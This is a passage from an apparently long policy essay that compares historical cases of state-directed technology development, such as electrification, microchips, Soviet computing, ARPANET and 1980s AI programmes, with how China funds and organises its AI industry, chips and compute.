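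| Share of homes with electricity | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, towns and other non-farm homes | 47% | 85% | 91% | 97% |
| Farms | 2% | 10% | 33% | 78% |

A mile of cable could serve hundreds of customers in a city but might serve three or four farms in the country. Power companies put the cost at up to $2,000 a mile and often wanted farmers to pay it. In 1935 fewer than 11 percent of farms had electricity, compared with 90 percent of city residents, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*.

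In May 1935 President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for rural power lines. A document from the period on ExplorePAHistory describes it as essentially a financing agency. Borrowers had 25 years to repay, at about the interest rate the government paid on its own debt. Congress authorised $410 million over ten years. The REA first hoped to work through private power companies, but they would not or could not accept its terms (*Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*), so it lent mainly to cooperatives that farmers set up for the purpose. Its engineers also simplified the design of the lines, which brought their cost below $1,000 a mile.

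By mid-1949 the REA had authorised $1.83 billion in loans, or about $660 for each of the 2.8 million customers its borrowers had connected. Almost 97 percent of farms had electricity by 1960, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. Private companies would have reached some of these farms anyway as incomes recovered from the Depression. But the share of farms with electricity hardly changed between 1930 and 1935, then tripled in the next five years.

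The farm loans reached customers who were too expensive for private companies to serve, which AI data centres are not.

### Britain's national grid

British companies and town councils also began supplying electricity in the early 1880s, but they built a patchwork of small systems. Parliament was partly responsible. An 1882 law let councils buy out a private supplier after 21 years, which discouraged investment, and most suppliers had permission to serve only one district. The historian Thomas Hughes counted 65 suppliers using ten frequencies in London before the First World War. Neighbouring systems often couldn't share power, so each supplier had to keep its own spare generating equipment.

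Britain's Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 set up a public corporation, the Central Electricity Board, to build a national high-voltage network. According to Science Museum Group's *Central Electricity Board 1926*, companies and councils kept their power stations and sold electricity to the Board, which resold it to local distributors. The Board decided which stations would supply the grid and when they would run.

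The grid served most of Britain by 1934. IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System*, from a Scottish engineering institution, reports that spare generating plant fell from 80 percent to about 15 percent by 1938. The reduction saved three-quarters of the grid's construction cost. Generating costs also fell by 24 percent, though bigger turbines would have lowered them somewhat even without a grid. The saving on spare plant is easier to credit to the Board, since suppliers can't share their reserves unless someone connects them.

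The Board had no authority over local distribution, which remained fragmented. The University of Guelph (2024) counts 666 separate undertakings in 1931 and some 560 in 1948, when the government nationalised the industry. Even so, the share of British homes with electricity rose from about 6 percent in 1919 to about two-thirds by 1939.

### The first customers for microchips

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 because it wanted better telephone switches. Its managers feared that the military would classify the device, so they kept it from the armed services until a week before the public announcement. This account comes from *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in microelectronics.

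In the 1950s the armed services funded several ways of making electronics smaller. The Army spent $26 million on tiny modules, the Navy backed circuits made from thin films, and the Air Force backed a method it called molecular electronics. None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit, or microchip, which puts a whole circuit on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then worked out how to mass-produce them.

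The government's main contribution was to buy chips when almost nobody else would. IBM was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company in 1960, and it decided against integrated circuits for its next computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile. By 1965 Minuteman had become the largest single buyer, according to the Computer History Museum. Slomovic gives total sales and the government's purchases, from which one can work out what private customers bought (the figures for 1962 and 1964 are partly estimates):

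| | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1968 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government purchases | $4 million | $35 million | $78 million | $115 million |
| Private purchases | None | $6 million | $70 million | $197 million |
| Government share | 100% | 85% | 53% | 37% |

Early orders mattered because manufacturers ruin fewer chips as they gain experience, so each working chip costs less. Apollo's engineers paid Fairchild $43.50 per chip for their first hundred in February 1962 and $29.10 two months later, according to EEJournal. The average price of an integrated circuit fell to about $2.33 by 1968. The armed services also wanted a second supplier for each chip, which spread know-how between companies.

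The government could do all this as a customer, at degree 2, without knowing which design would win. Its own research programmes had mostly backed losing designs, but it was willing to buy a better one from elsewhere. Computer makers also needed smaller and more reliable circuits, so private demand would probably have come eventually. Military and space orders may have brought it forward by several years.

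The government had much less influence once the market had grown. In 1979 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips, because commercial manufacturers were losing interest in its small and demanding orders. The cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused to take part, citing possible security restrictions, and by 1988 was preparing to launch a chip with over a million transistors. A government that tried to steer frontier AI through its purchases would be in a similar position, because developers already have many private customers.

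### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had 26 institutes and design bureaux working on computers, and their machines were mostly incompatible. One line of computers used six bits to store a character and another used seven. A planned economy had produced a patchwork much like that of Britain's electricity suppliers. These details come from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who later ran the programme meant to make Soviet computers compatible.

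IBM had just dealt with the same problem. Its System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. IBM spent about $5 billion on it, more than the Manhattan Project cost even after adjusting for inflation, and failure might have ruined the company. Private companies can therefore also make very large, centrally directed bets.

In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended adopting the architecture of IBM's System/360, meaning the instructions and data formats that its programs relied on. The main reason was that Soviet engineers hoped to obtain IBM's programs despite the Western embargo. The commission's chairman, Anatoly Dorodnitsyn, said in 1969 that the Soviet stock of software was about where America's had been in 1960. It is unclear when the authorities made the decision. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4,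 No. 3*, reported that a senior Soviet official had leaked it about ten years earlier, while the official history dated it to December 1969.

Przhiyalkovsky says that nobody proposed an alternative in 1967, but in *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) found in declassified archives that the authorities ignored other options from leading scientists, partly because each department looked after its own interests. Przhiyalkovsky also describes an attempt to change course in 1969, when Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, wanted to switch to a related architecture that Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens were using, because both companies were willing to help. He was overruled and left the project.

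The programme grew to include 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers in six countries. It produced compatible computers, the first of which passed its tests in 1971. But the Soviet Defence Ministry supervised the designs, which made the computers heavier and more expensive. The ministry then bought no more than a fifth of the output, so civilian customers paid extra for features that only the military needed.

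Copying removed much of the risk of designing something new, as the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) acknowledged. But it meant waiting for IBM to finish a product before starting on the Soviet version. The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers that matched Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of around fifteen years. Weak chip manufacturing and poor maintenance also contributed to the lag.

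The Soviet Union also had far fewer computers. In January 1970 it had 5,500, compared with 62,500 in the United States, according to The Digital Antiquarian. Time later reported 22,000 Soviet computers and 300,000 American ones, and three-quarters of the American machines were doing commercial work such as billing. Soviet manufacturers had no comparable group of customers to learn from. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes Soviet officials' fear that widespread computers would weaken the state's control of information.

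### Why OGAS was never built

In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed the most ambitious Soviet plan to the country's leadership, a computer network that would run the economy. His All-State Automated System, or OGAS, would link some 20,000 mainframes in factories and other workplaces to hundreds of regional centres and a hub in Moscow. *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017) puts the cost at 20 billion roubles over 30 years and the operating staff at 300,000 people.

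Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, on 1 October 1970. His two most important supporters, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke about a poultry farm where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. He wanted more computers in individual workplaces but no network between them, and he mostly got his way. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* names the ministries, the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee as OGAS's main opponents. The statisticians and planners feared losing influence.

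Benjamin Peters, a media historian, considers this rivalry the main reason that the Soviet Union had no civilian internet. In the introduction to his book, reproduced in e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation*, he contrasts it with the cooperation among American agencies and universities: "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." In a 2016 conference paper, *The Soviet Internet*, he rejects technological backwardness as an explanation because the Soviet military already had working networks.

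In his review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Yee (2017) is not convinced by the book's argument. He thinks OGAS failed because it was a huge project that depended on reforming the entire Soviet economy. The early American network had hardly any set goals and could use computers and telephone lines that the United States already had in abundance.

The number of computers supports Yee's explanation, since OGAS needed more than three times as many mainframes as the Soviet Union had computers of any kind in 1970. The military networks show that Soviet engineers could connect computers, but not that they could do it on this scale. Peters's explanation still accounts well for the Politburo's decision, because ministers could have approved a smaller network and chose not to. The two explanations also overlap, because a plan to reorganise the whole economy was bound to threaten almost every ministry.

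When an interviewer asked whether rivalry had held back other parts of the Soviet economy, Peters left that question to others (ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*). In both OGAS and the Soviet Moon programme, though, the state's formal control over everything did not make its own departments cooperate.

### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

The internet began at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, obtained about $1 million to connect the computers that ARPA was already paying for at universities and laboratories. A private company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the machines that routed data between them. The first link connected the University of California, Los Angeles, to Stanford on 29 October 1969 (Gizmodo).

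AT&T turned down a chance to take over this network, ARPANET, in the early 1970s. Private companies did build computer networks, but these usually worked only with one manufacturer's equipment or for one company's subscribers. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, supported by ARPA, published a set of rules that let different networks exchange data. The Defense Department made every computer on ARPANET adopt the resulting standard, TCP/IP, on 1 January 1983. This order applied only to users of a network that the government paid for.

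The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American civilian research, opened a network called NSFNET to academic users in 1986. A group of Michigan universities soon took over running it, while IBM supplied equipment and the telephone company MCI supplied lines. The NSF spent about $200 million on the programme from 1986 to 1995. It barred most commercial traffic from the main network, so companies that wanted to carry it built their own networks.

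By the early 1990s these companies could provide the service themselves. The NSF paid for four exchange points where they could connect to each other, and gave regional academic networks temporary subsidies to buy service from the companies. It switched off its own main network on 30 April 1995. Unlike many public programmes, NSFNET had a planned end, and its successors were ready.

Governments did worse when they tried to choose the internet's technology for everyone. From August 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy network equipment that supported OSI, a rival to TCP/IP designed by international committees. Agencies and companies mostly kept using TCP/IP because it already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. France had more success with Minitel, a national online service. Its state telephone company began giving away terminals in the early 1980s, and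 millions of people could look up phone numbers or book trains years before they had the web. But Minitel was a closed system under one operator, and the internet eventually overtook it.

### Two attempts to direct AI in the 1980s

Two democracies have tried to develop AI through large public programmes. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason, understand ordinary language and draw on large stores of knowledge. MITI paid for a central institute in Tokyo, and eight electronics companies lent it researchers. The institute committed early to logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and to special machines that would do this on many processors at once.

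The project cost more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) over ten years. It produced working parallel computers and trained many young researchers, but its machines could not hold a normal conversation or reason usefully about everyday matters. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted the project's specialised ones. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

American officials answered with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. DARPA, as ARPA was now called, spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The agency promised three products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The plan depended on progress in several layers, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Better chips would allow faster computers, which would run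 better AI software, and the software would make the three products work. DARPA scheduled all of this, although nobody knew when the necessary discoveries would come.

In its first public demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle drove about a kilometre at walking pace. Later versions went faster but made errors in shadows and changing light, and the Army never got a vehicle it could use. DARPA moved much of the money from AI to parallel computers in the late 1980s. That part of the programme did better and helped create a new generation of supercomputers.

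The best explanation for the failure of both programmes is that the technology was not ready, rather than that the state directed the work. The programmes had different amounts of state direction. MITI ran one institute with one main approach, while DARPA gave contracts to many companies and universities. Both missed the same goal in the same decade, and so did private companies. Several American firms sold expensive computers for AI programs, and their market collapsed in 1987.

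MITI's record with other technology supports the same conclusion. From 1976 to 1980 it organised five companies to develop better ways to make memory chips. The project cost about ¥70 billion, of which the government paid roughly 40 percent, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies led the world market. Other firms and good management also contributed. But the same ministry had succeeded with a similar consortium, and the most obvious difference was that in 1976 everybody knew what a better memory chip would be.

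Top-down direction seems to have made the Fifth Generation project's problems worse. The project kept to its specialised machines for the full ten years, as one might expect of an organisation with a soft budget constraint. DARPA's contracts covered a wider range of work, which gave it more chances of a lucky success. It helped fund a group at Carnegie Mellon University that trained a small neural network to steer a van in 1989. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, later became the basis of modern AI.

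Neural networks needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained the network that convinced most of the field that the approach worked, using two graphics chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. Canada had funded neural network research when it was unfashionable, while the money for the chips came from people who played games. No government programme had planned to bring the research and the chips together.

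### Who took the risk?

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues from histories like these that governments have done much more than correct market failures. She says they have funded the riskiest early research and created new markets, with private investors arriving once success looked likely. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and other technologies developed with public money. She thinks the public should get a share of the profits, for example through royalties or shares in companies.

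Alberto Mingardi argued in a 2015 critique, and again with Deirdre McCloskey in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), that Mazzucato credits the state with results it did not intend. The Air Force wanted a missile and had no plan for the personal computer. They also object that she says too little about public failures and about what taxpayers would have done with the money. Many people contribute to any invention, so the fact that the state paid for one part doesn't show that the whole depended on it.

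Her argument is strongest for the internet, where ARPA paid for the early work and AT&T, the company best placed to take over, declined to do so. But it is weak for electricity in American cities, where private investors took most of the early risk.

Microchips fall in between, because Texas Instruments and Fairchild paid to invent them and the government took the risk of buying them first. Noyce, a Fairchild executive, estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending. Critics could point to the small public share, and Mazzucato to the private money that followed. But the comparison leaves out the government's orders, which came to about $35 million in 1964 alone.

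Mazzucato's argument about risk does not require top-down mobilisation. She praises DARPA partly because its managers could support many groups and change direction quickly. An agency can take large risks through grants and contracts, at degrees 1 and 2, while leaving companies free to decline them.

### Where these cases fall on the scale

| Case | What the state supplied | Degree | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
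| Electricity in US cities | Protected territories, price control | 1 | Most homes connected by 1930 |
| Electricity on US farms | Cheap loans | About 3 | 78% of farms by 1950 |
| Britain's grid | National network, instructions to power stations | 4 to 5 | Much less spare plant |
| US microchips | Research money, first large orders | 1 to 2 | Private buyers in the majority by 1967 |
| Soviet computers | Money, designs, factories | 5 | Compatible machines, growing lag |
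| OGAS | Research institutes | Planned as 5 | No national network |
| The internet | Research money, two early networks | 1 to 3 | Commercial carriers took over in 1995 |
| Fifth Generation | Goals, money, central institute | 5, on a small scale | Missed its main goals |
| Strategic Computing | Goals, research contracts | 1 to 2 | Missed its AI goals, helped supercomputing |

Most of the successes are at degrees 1 to 3, which counts against the idea that democracies always need more direction than that to build something large. Britain's grid is an exception, because a public board took charge in peacetime, gave orders to private power stations and did better than the fragmented system before it. The board's job was easier because engineers already knew how to build the network, customers already wanted electricity, and a country needs only one set of main power lines. The memory-chip project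 also had a known target, but Japan's companies went on competing with each other to sell the chips.

Strategic Computing is an exception in the other direction, because it used the same light methods that had worked for ARPANET and still missed its main goals. ARPANET connected computers that already existed in 1969, whereas nobody could supply a reliable self-driving vehicle in 1985 under any kind of contract.

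The Soviet cases are hard to place because the state owned every institute and factory, which puts them at degree 5, but ministries and designers often pursued their own plans. Mamali (2017), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, quotes Peters's description of the Soviet command economy as "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice", meaning that rival bodies competed without a clear order of rank. By that description, Glushkov faced less central direction in 1970 than a British power station manager had in 1935.

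## How China organises its AI industry

China's AI policy is less centralised in practice than on paper. The Communist Party sets national goals for AI, as the case for mobilisation assumes, but provinces and cities compete to carry them out, and private companies build most of the leading models. The RAND study *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) describes a highly centralised policy apparatus on top of an economy that is still decentralised.

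### From a national plan to local spending

A national goal for AI becomes spending in roughly five steps:

1. Party leaders set the priority. The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in 2017. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 mentions AI more than fifty times, nearly five times as often as the previous one.
2. Ministries turn the priority into targets. The industry ministry and other agencies want factories to be using 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027, for example.
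3. National funds offer some of the money. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and provinces that want a share usually have to commit money of their own.
4. Provinces and cities add subsidies and compete to attract AI companies.
5. Companies decide what to develop and apply for the support.

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, which traces much of this chain, treats the ministries' figures as signals of what Beijing wants, because local officials work out the details. These officials win promotion by delivering visible results while in office, so they quickly copy whatever has worked elsewhere.

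Compute vouchers spread in this way after the state planning agency encouraged them in December 2023. A city typically pays 30 to 60 percent of what a company spends on renting computing time. Most vouchers are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing pays 40 percent of the bill for Chinese-made compute and 30 percent for foreign compute. On a bill of 1 million yuan, a company would pay 600,000 yuan itself for Chinese chips or 700,000 for foreign ones. Chinese chips are therefore cheaper for the company unless they cost over about 17 percent more for the same work. This policy is much closer to degree 1 than to degree 4, because the city changes the price but the company decides which chips to use.

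Central planners have more say over where data centres go. Since 2022 a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has steered them towards eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power. American Affairs writes that this plan forces western provinces to specialise, but also that the successful ones received no instructions and specialised because of their natural advantages. The second explanation fits Guizhou well. This poor, mountainous province has cheap hydroelectric power and a cool climate, which would attract data centres under any system. American Affairs puts the expected AI compute of its more than fifty data centres at about 47,000 H100s, or a quarter of what xAI has at its Colossus site in Memphis. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute.)

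Competition between provinces also produces duplication. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His complaint suggests that he does not control investment directly. Xi has added other criteria for assessing local officials, but DiPippo and colleagues report that economic growth still matters most for their promotion.

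### State and private money

| Source | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Launched in 2025 |
| National chip fund, three rounds | 683 billion yuan (about $95 billion) | 2014, 2019 and 2024 |
| Bank of China finance for AI | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Announced in 2025, over five years |
| Government guidance funds, all industries | 13 trillion yuan promised (about $1.8 trillion) | Total by 2025 |
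| Chinese internet companies, data centres | $70 billion | 2026 forecast |
| Four American technology companies | $730 billion | 2026 forecast |

The figures for the chip fund and the guidance funds come from DiPippo and colleagues. The forecast for Chinese internet companies is from Goldman Sachs, as quoted in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post on Introl's company blog.

The national AI fund is small, worth slightly less than the US government paid for its stake in Intel. At their third-quarter 2026 pace, the four American companies would spend as much as all three rounds of the chip fund combined in about six weeks. Chinese internet companies were due to spend more than eight times the AI fund's starting capital in one year. Private money therefore funds much of China's AI industry too, though state banks can add a lot of cheap credit.

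The largest state figure, the 13 trillion yuan for guidance funds, is the least reliable. A government provides the first money for these investment funds and sets their priorities, while professional managers choose the companies. Governments had invested only about half of the 13 trillion yuan by 2025. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 guidance funds, which found that by 2021 only 26 percent had raised as much as they planned and only about a third had made any investments.

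Local funds also have trouble backing uncertain research. Many must invest within their own province or city, even if it has no promising companies. More than half made start-ups promise to buy back the fund's shares if they missed a target, which made the investment something like a loan. This avoids the soft budget constraint, because a failing company can't expect a rescue, but it also deters anyone whose idea might take ten years to work. The funds typically last six or seven years, while DiPippo and colleagues think many companies developing difficult technology need 12 to 15. In January 2025 Beijing told the funds to tolerate more failures, and a year later it introduced central investment lists and annual evaluations. It is too early to tell whether managers will take more risks under closer supervision.

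### Private laboratories and the Party

DeepSeek began in 2023 as a project of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its early models. Alibaba could finance its Qwen models from online shopping and cloud computing. According to DiPippo and colleagues, the Party deliberately leaves fast-moving industries such as AI and electric vehicles mainly to private firms, while it wants state-owned companies to run heavy and security-sensitive industries.

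Stone, China's first private computer company, is an early precedent. Engineers founded it in 1984, Nicholas Bequelin writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, and it soon overtook state-led efforts to write software for entering Chinese characters. Ministries and state-owned companies became its first customers. Although the state had failed as a developer, it was useful as a buyer, much as the US government was for American microchips.

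The Party still has ways to control private companies. State bodies hold stakes of 1 or 2 percent in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, and these "golden shares" can carry a board seat and a veto. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and its founder, Jack Ma, largely disappeared from public view for about five years. Bequelin says officials and companies depend on each other, officials for growth and jobs and companies for licences and credit. The Party can easily use these powers to stop a company, but they are less useful for deciding what a company should invent.

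### Three studies of Chinese industrial policy

Much of the evidence on how well the Chinese state directs industry comes from outside AI. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied the direct subsidies that companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges received from 2007 to 2018. Companies with lower estimated total factor productivity received more money, and subsidies appeared to reduce recipients' later productivity growth. Even subsidies meant for research or new equipment had no positive effect on that growth.

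*Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of a study, reports that government subsidies rose from $4 billion in 2008 to $29 billion in 2018 and went mainly to large companies. Recipients employed more people at first but fewer later, possibly because some had inflated their headcounts to qualify. The study's main weakness is that officials may give money to companies already in trouble, whose productivity would have stagnated anyway. It also leaves out cheap loans and land, as well as start-ups, which are important in AI.

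In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2023) examined China's campaign to become the world's largest shipbuilder. Beijing published little about the subsidies, so they used company data from 1998 to 2014 to model when shipyards open, close, invest and build. With this model, they inferred how much support would explain the shipyards' behaviour and estimated what would have happened without it.

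The campaign achieved its goal at a high cost. In a column that FastBull republished, the same economists estimated that it raised investment by 140 percent, more than doubled the rate at which new shipyards opened and increased China's share of the world market by over 40 percent. But every 100 yuan of production and investment subsidies during the boom produced a gain of only 38 yuan. Subsidies in the downturn would have produced considerably more. An earlier paper, *China's Industrial Policy*, found that subsidies for opening new shipyards were wasteful, while those for production and investment could be justified if the aim was market share. Officials later drew up a "white list" of shipyards to support, but *Industrial policy* (2019) reports that the list did not include the most efficient ones.

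*Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the most favourable of the three studies and the only one about AI. It examines Chinese facial-recognition companies that sold software to the police. A contract with a police force that had many surveillance cameras gave a company far more video to train on. The study compares companies before and after they won contracts, some with data-rich forces and others with data-poor ones. Those that got more data later developed substantially more software for commercial customers as well.

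This is a benefit of degree 2, in which the state is a customer that gives firms data as well as money. It would be hard to repeat with language models, which learn mostly from text and code that the police don't own. A democracy could use the same method with health or weather records, but it couldn't supply police video on the same scale without also copying the surveillance.

### Electric cars, solar panels and empty data centres

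Chinese industrial policy looks most successful in electric cars and solar panels. China makes well over half of the world's electric cars and dominates the production of batteries and solar panels. DiPippo and colleagues think state support helped by easing the shortage of finance and building whole supply chains at once. It was most useful where the technology already worked and costs fell as factories produced more. They warn that Beijing often backs industries that are already growing, which makes its choices look better than they were.

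Rivalry between provinces contributed to this success. Many local governments backed their own car or battery maker. Most of these companies had no hope of leading the market, but the competition forced costs down. The price wars and excess capacity that Beijing now condemns may have helped make the survivors so competitive. DiPippo and colleagues therefore doubt that Beijing can get rid of the waste without losing some of the benefits.

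A 2025 International Monetary Fund study estimated that industrial policy had lowered China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent and its GDP by up to 2 percent. That is a poor result for a government that wanted growth, but one that mainly wanted to control the supply of batteries might accept it.

When local governments build data centres before they know who the customers will be, much of the capacity can go unused. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese developers had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in the previous two years, and quoted rough claims in Chinese media that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was idle. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese industry, also mentions poorly built data centres in the national computing network.

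China nevertheless had too few good AI chips. Huawei was putting off sales abroad for this reason, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026). The two findings are compatible because a remote data centre with old chips and a slow network is of little use to a company that wants to train a large model. Officials can order the construction of a data centre much more easily than they can ensure it meets such a company's needs.

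The same is true of start-ups. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* notes that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. It interprets this as a result of industrial policy, since the state deliberately funds many companies early. That could be sensible for research, where most attempts fail, but in the shipbuilding study, subsidies for new entrants were the least effective kind.

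### Chips, the hardest case

The Chinese state has intervened most in chipmaking. Lithography machines print a chip's circuits with light, and the finest circuits are very difficult to print without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to expose each layer several times with older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

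The national chip fund has had mixed results. It reported a 125 percent return on its first round of investments between 2014 and 2019, but investigators later accused senior managers of embezzlement and of steering billions to favoured firms. Local government also gave large sums to Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up that planned to make advanced chips but collapsed without producing any.

The effort to build an EUV machine is the closest thing China has to a Manhattan Project. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, with the help of former ASML engineers. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes, under a senior Party leader. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for a working chip by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

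This is about degree 5, and the conditions suit central direction. ASML has already built such a machine, so the engineers know the task is possible and are copying a known design instead of choosing between untested ones. ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype to chips for sale. Even the later Chinese date would be much faster than that, but still too late for many of the AGI forecasts in this debate. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to have such machines until after 2030.

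Beijing has pushed companies to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Beijing told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Analysts at Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years, partly because of American restrictions. Telling companies whose chips to use comes close to degree 4.

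This can delay developers. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software for much of the difficulty of using these chips. By 2026 some companies reported more success. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is correct, developers can train very large models on domestic hardware, though doing so is probably more expensive.

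Huawei's main problem in 2026 was memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese manufacturers had only begun to produce in quantity. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. It expected Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, of which only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory and half would use a slower kind of memory.

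Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, and each would be six to seven times as powerful on average. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

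### One data centre and the national gap

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. In the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated its compute from satellite images and chip sales. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which Huawei chips were inside from sales at the time each building opened. They arrived at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

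Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a far bigger centre that uses only Chinese chips. The two findings may not conflict, because Z.ai had switched on only part of the centre, and a building's planned power supply does not show how many chips it contains.

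One site is also a poor guide to a whole country's AI compute. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, say the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent. *US vs China*, a website that collects data on the AI race, gives a larger gap, but it uses a list of known AI clusters from March 2025 that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total.

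| Comparison | American lead |
| --- | --- |
| All AI compute, around 2025 | 5 to 1 |
| Known AI clusters, March 2025 | 7 or 8 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger, November 2026 | 14 to 1 |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | 25 to 1 |

The last comparison exaggerates the national gap, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only chip designer. Chinese companies also still own many Nvidia chips bought in earlier years, which count towards the national total. But some of the difference is real, and if new Chinese supply remains so far behind, the gap in total compute will grow. Chinese companies can partly avoid this by using data centres in Malaysia and other neighbouring countries.

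### How much of the gap comes from export controls?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. These controls affect almost every weakness in Huawei's production, from circuit density to memory supply.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so this would be 3.4 times Huawei's expected output for the year, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. The exported chips and Huawei's output together would equal about a sixth of Nvidia's output, compared with less than 4 percent for Huawei alone.

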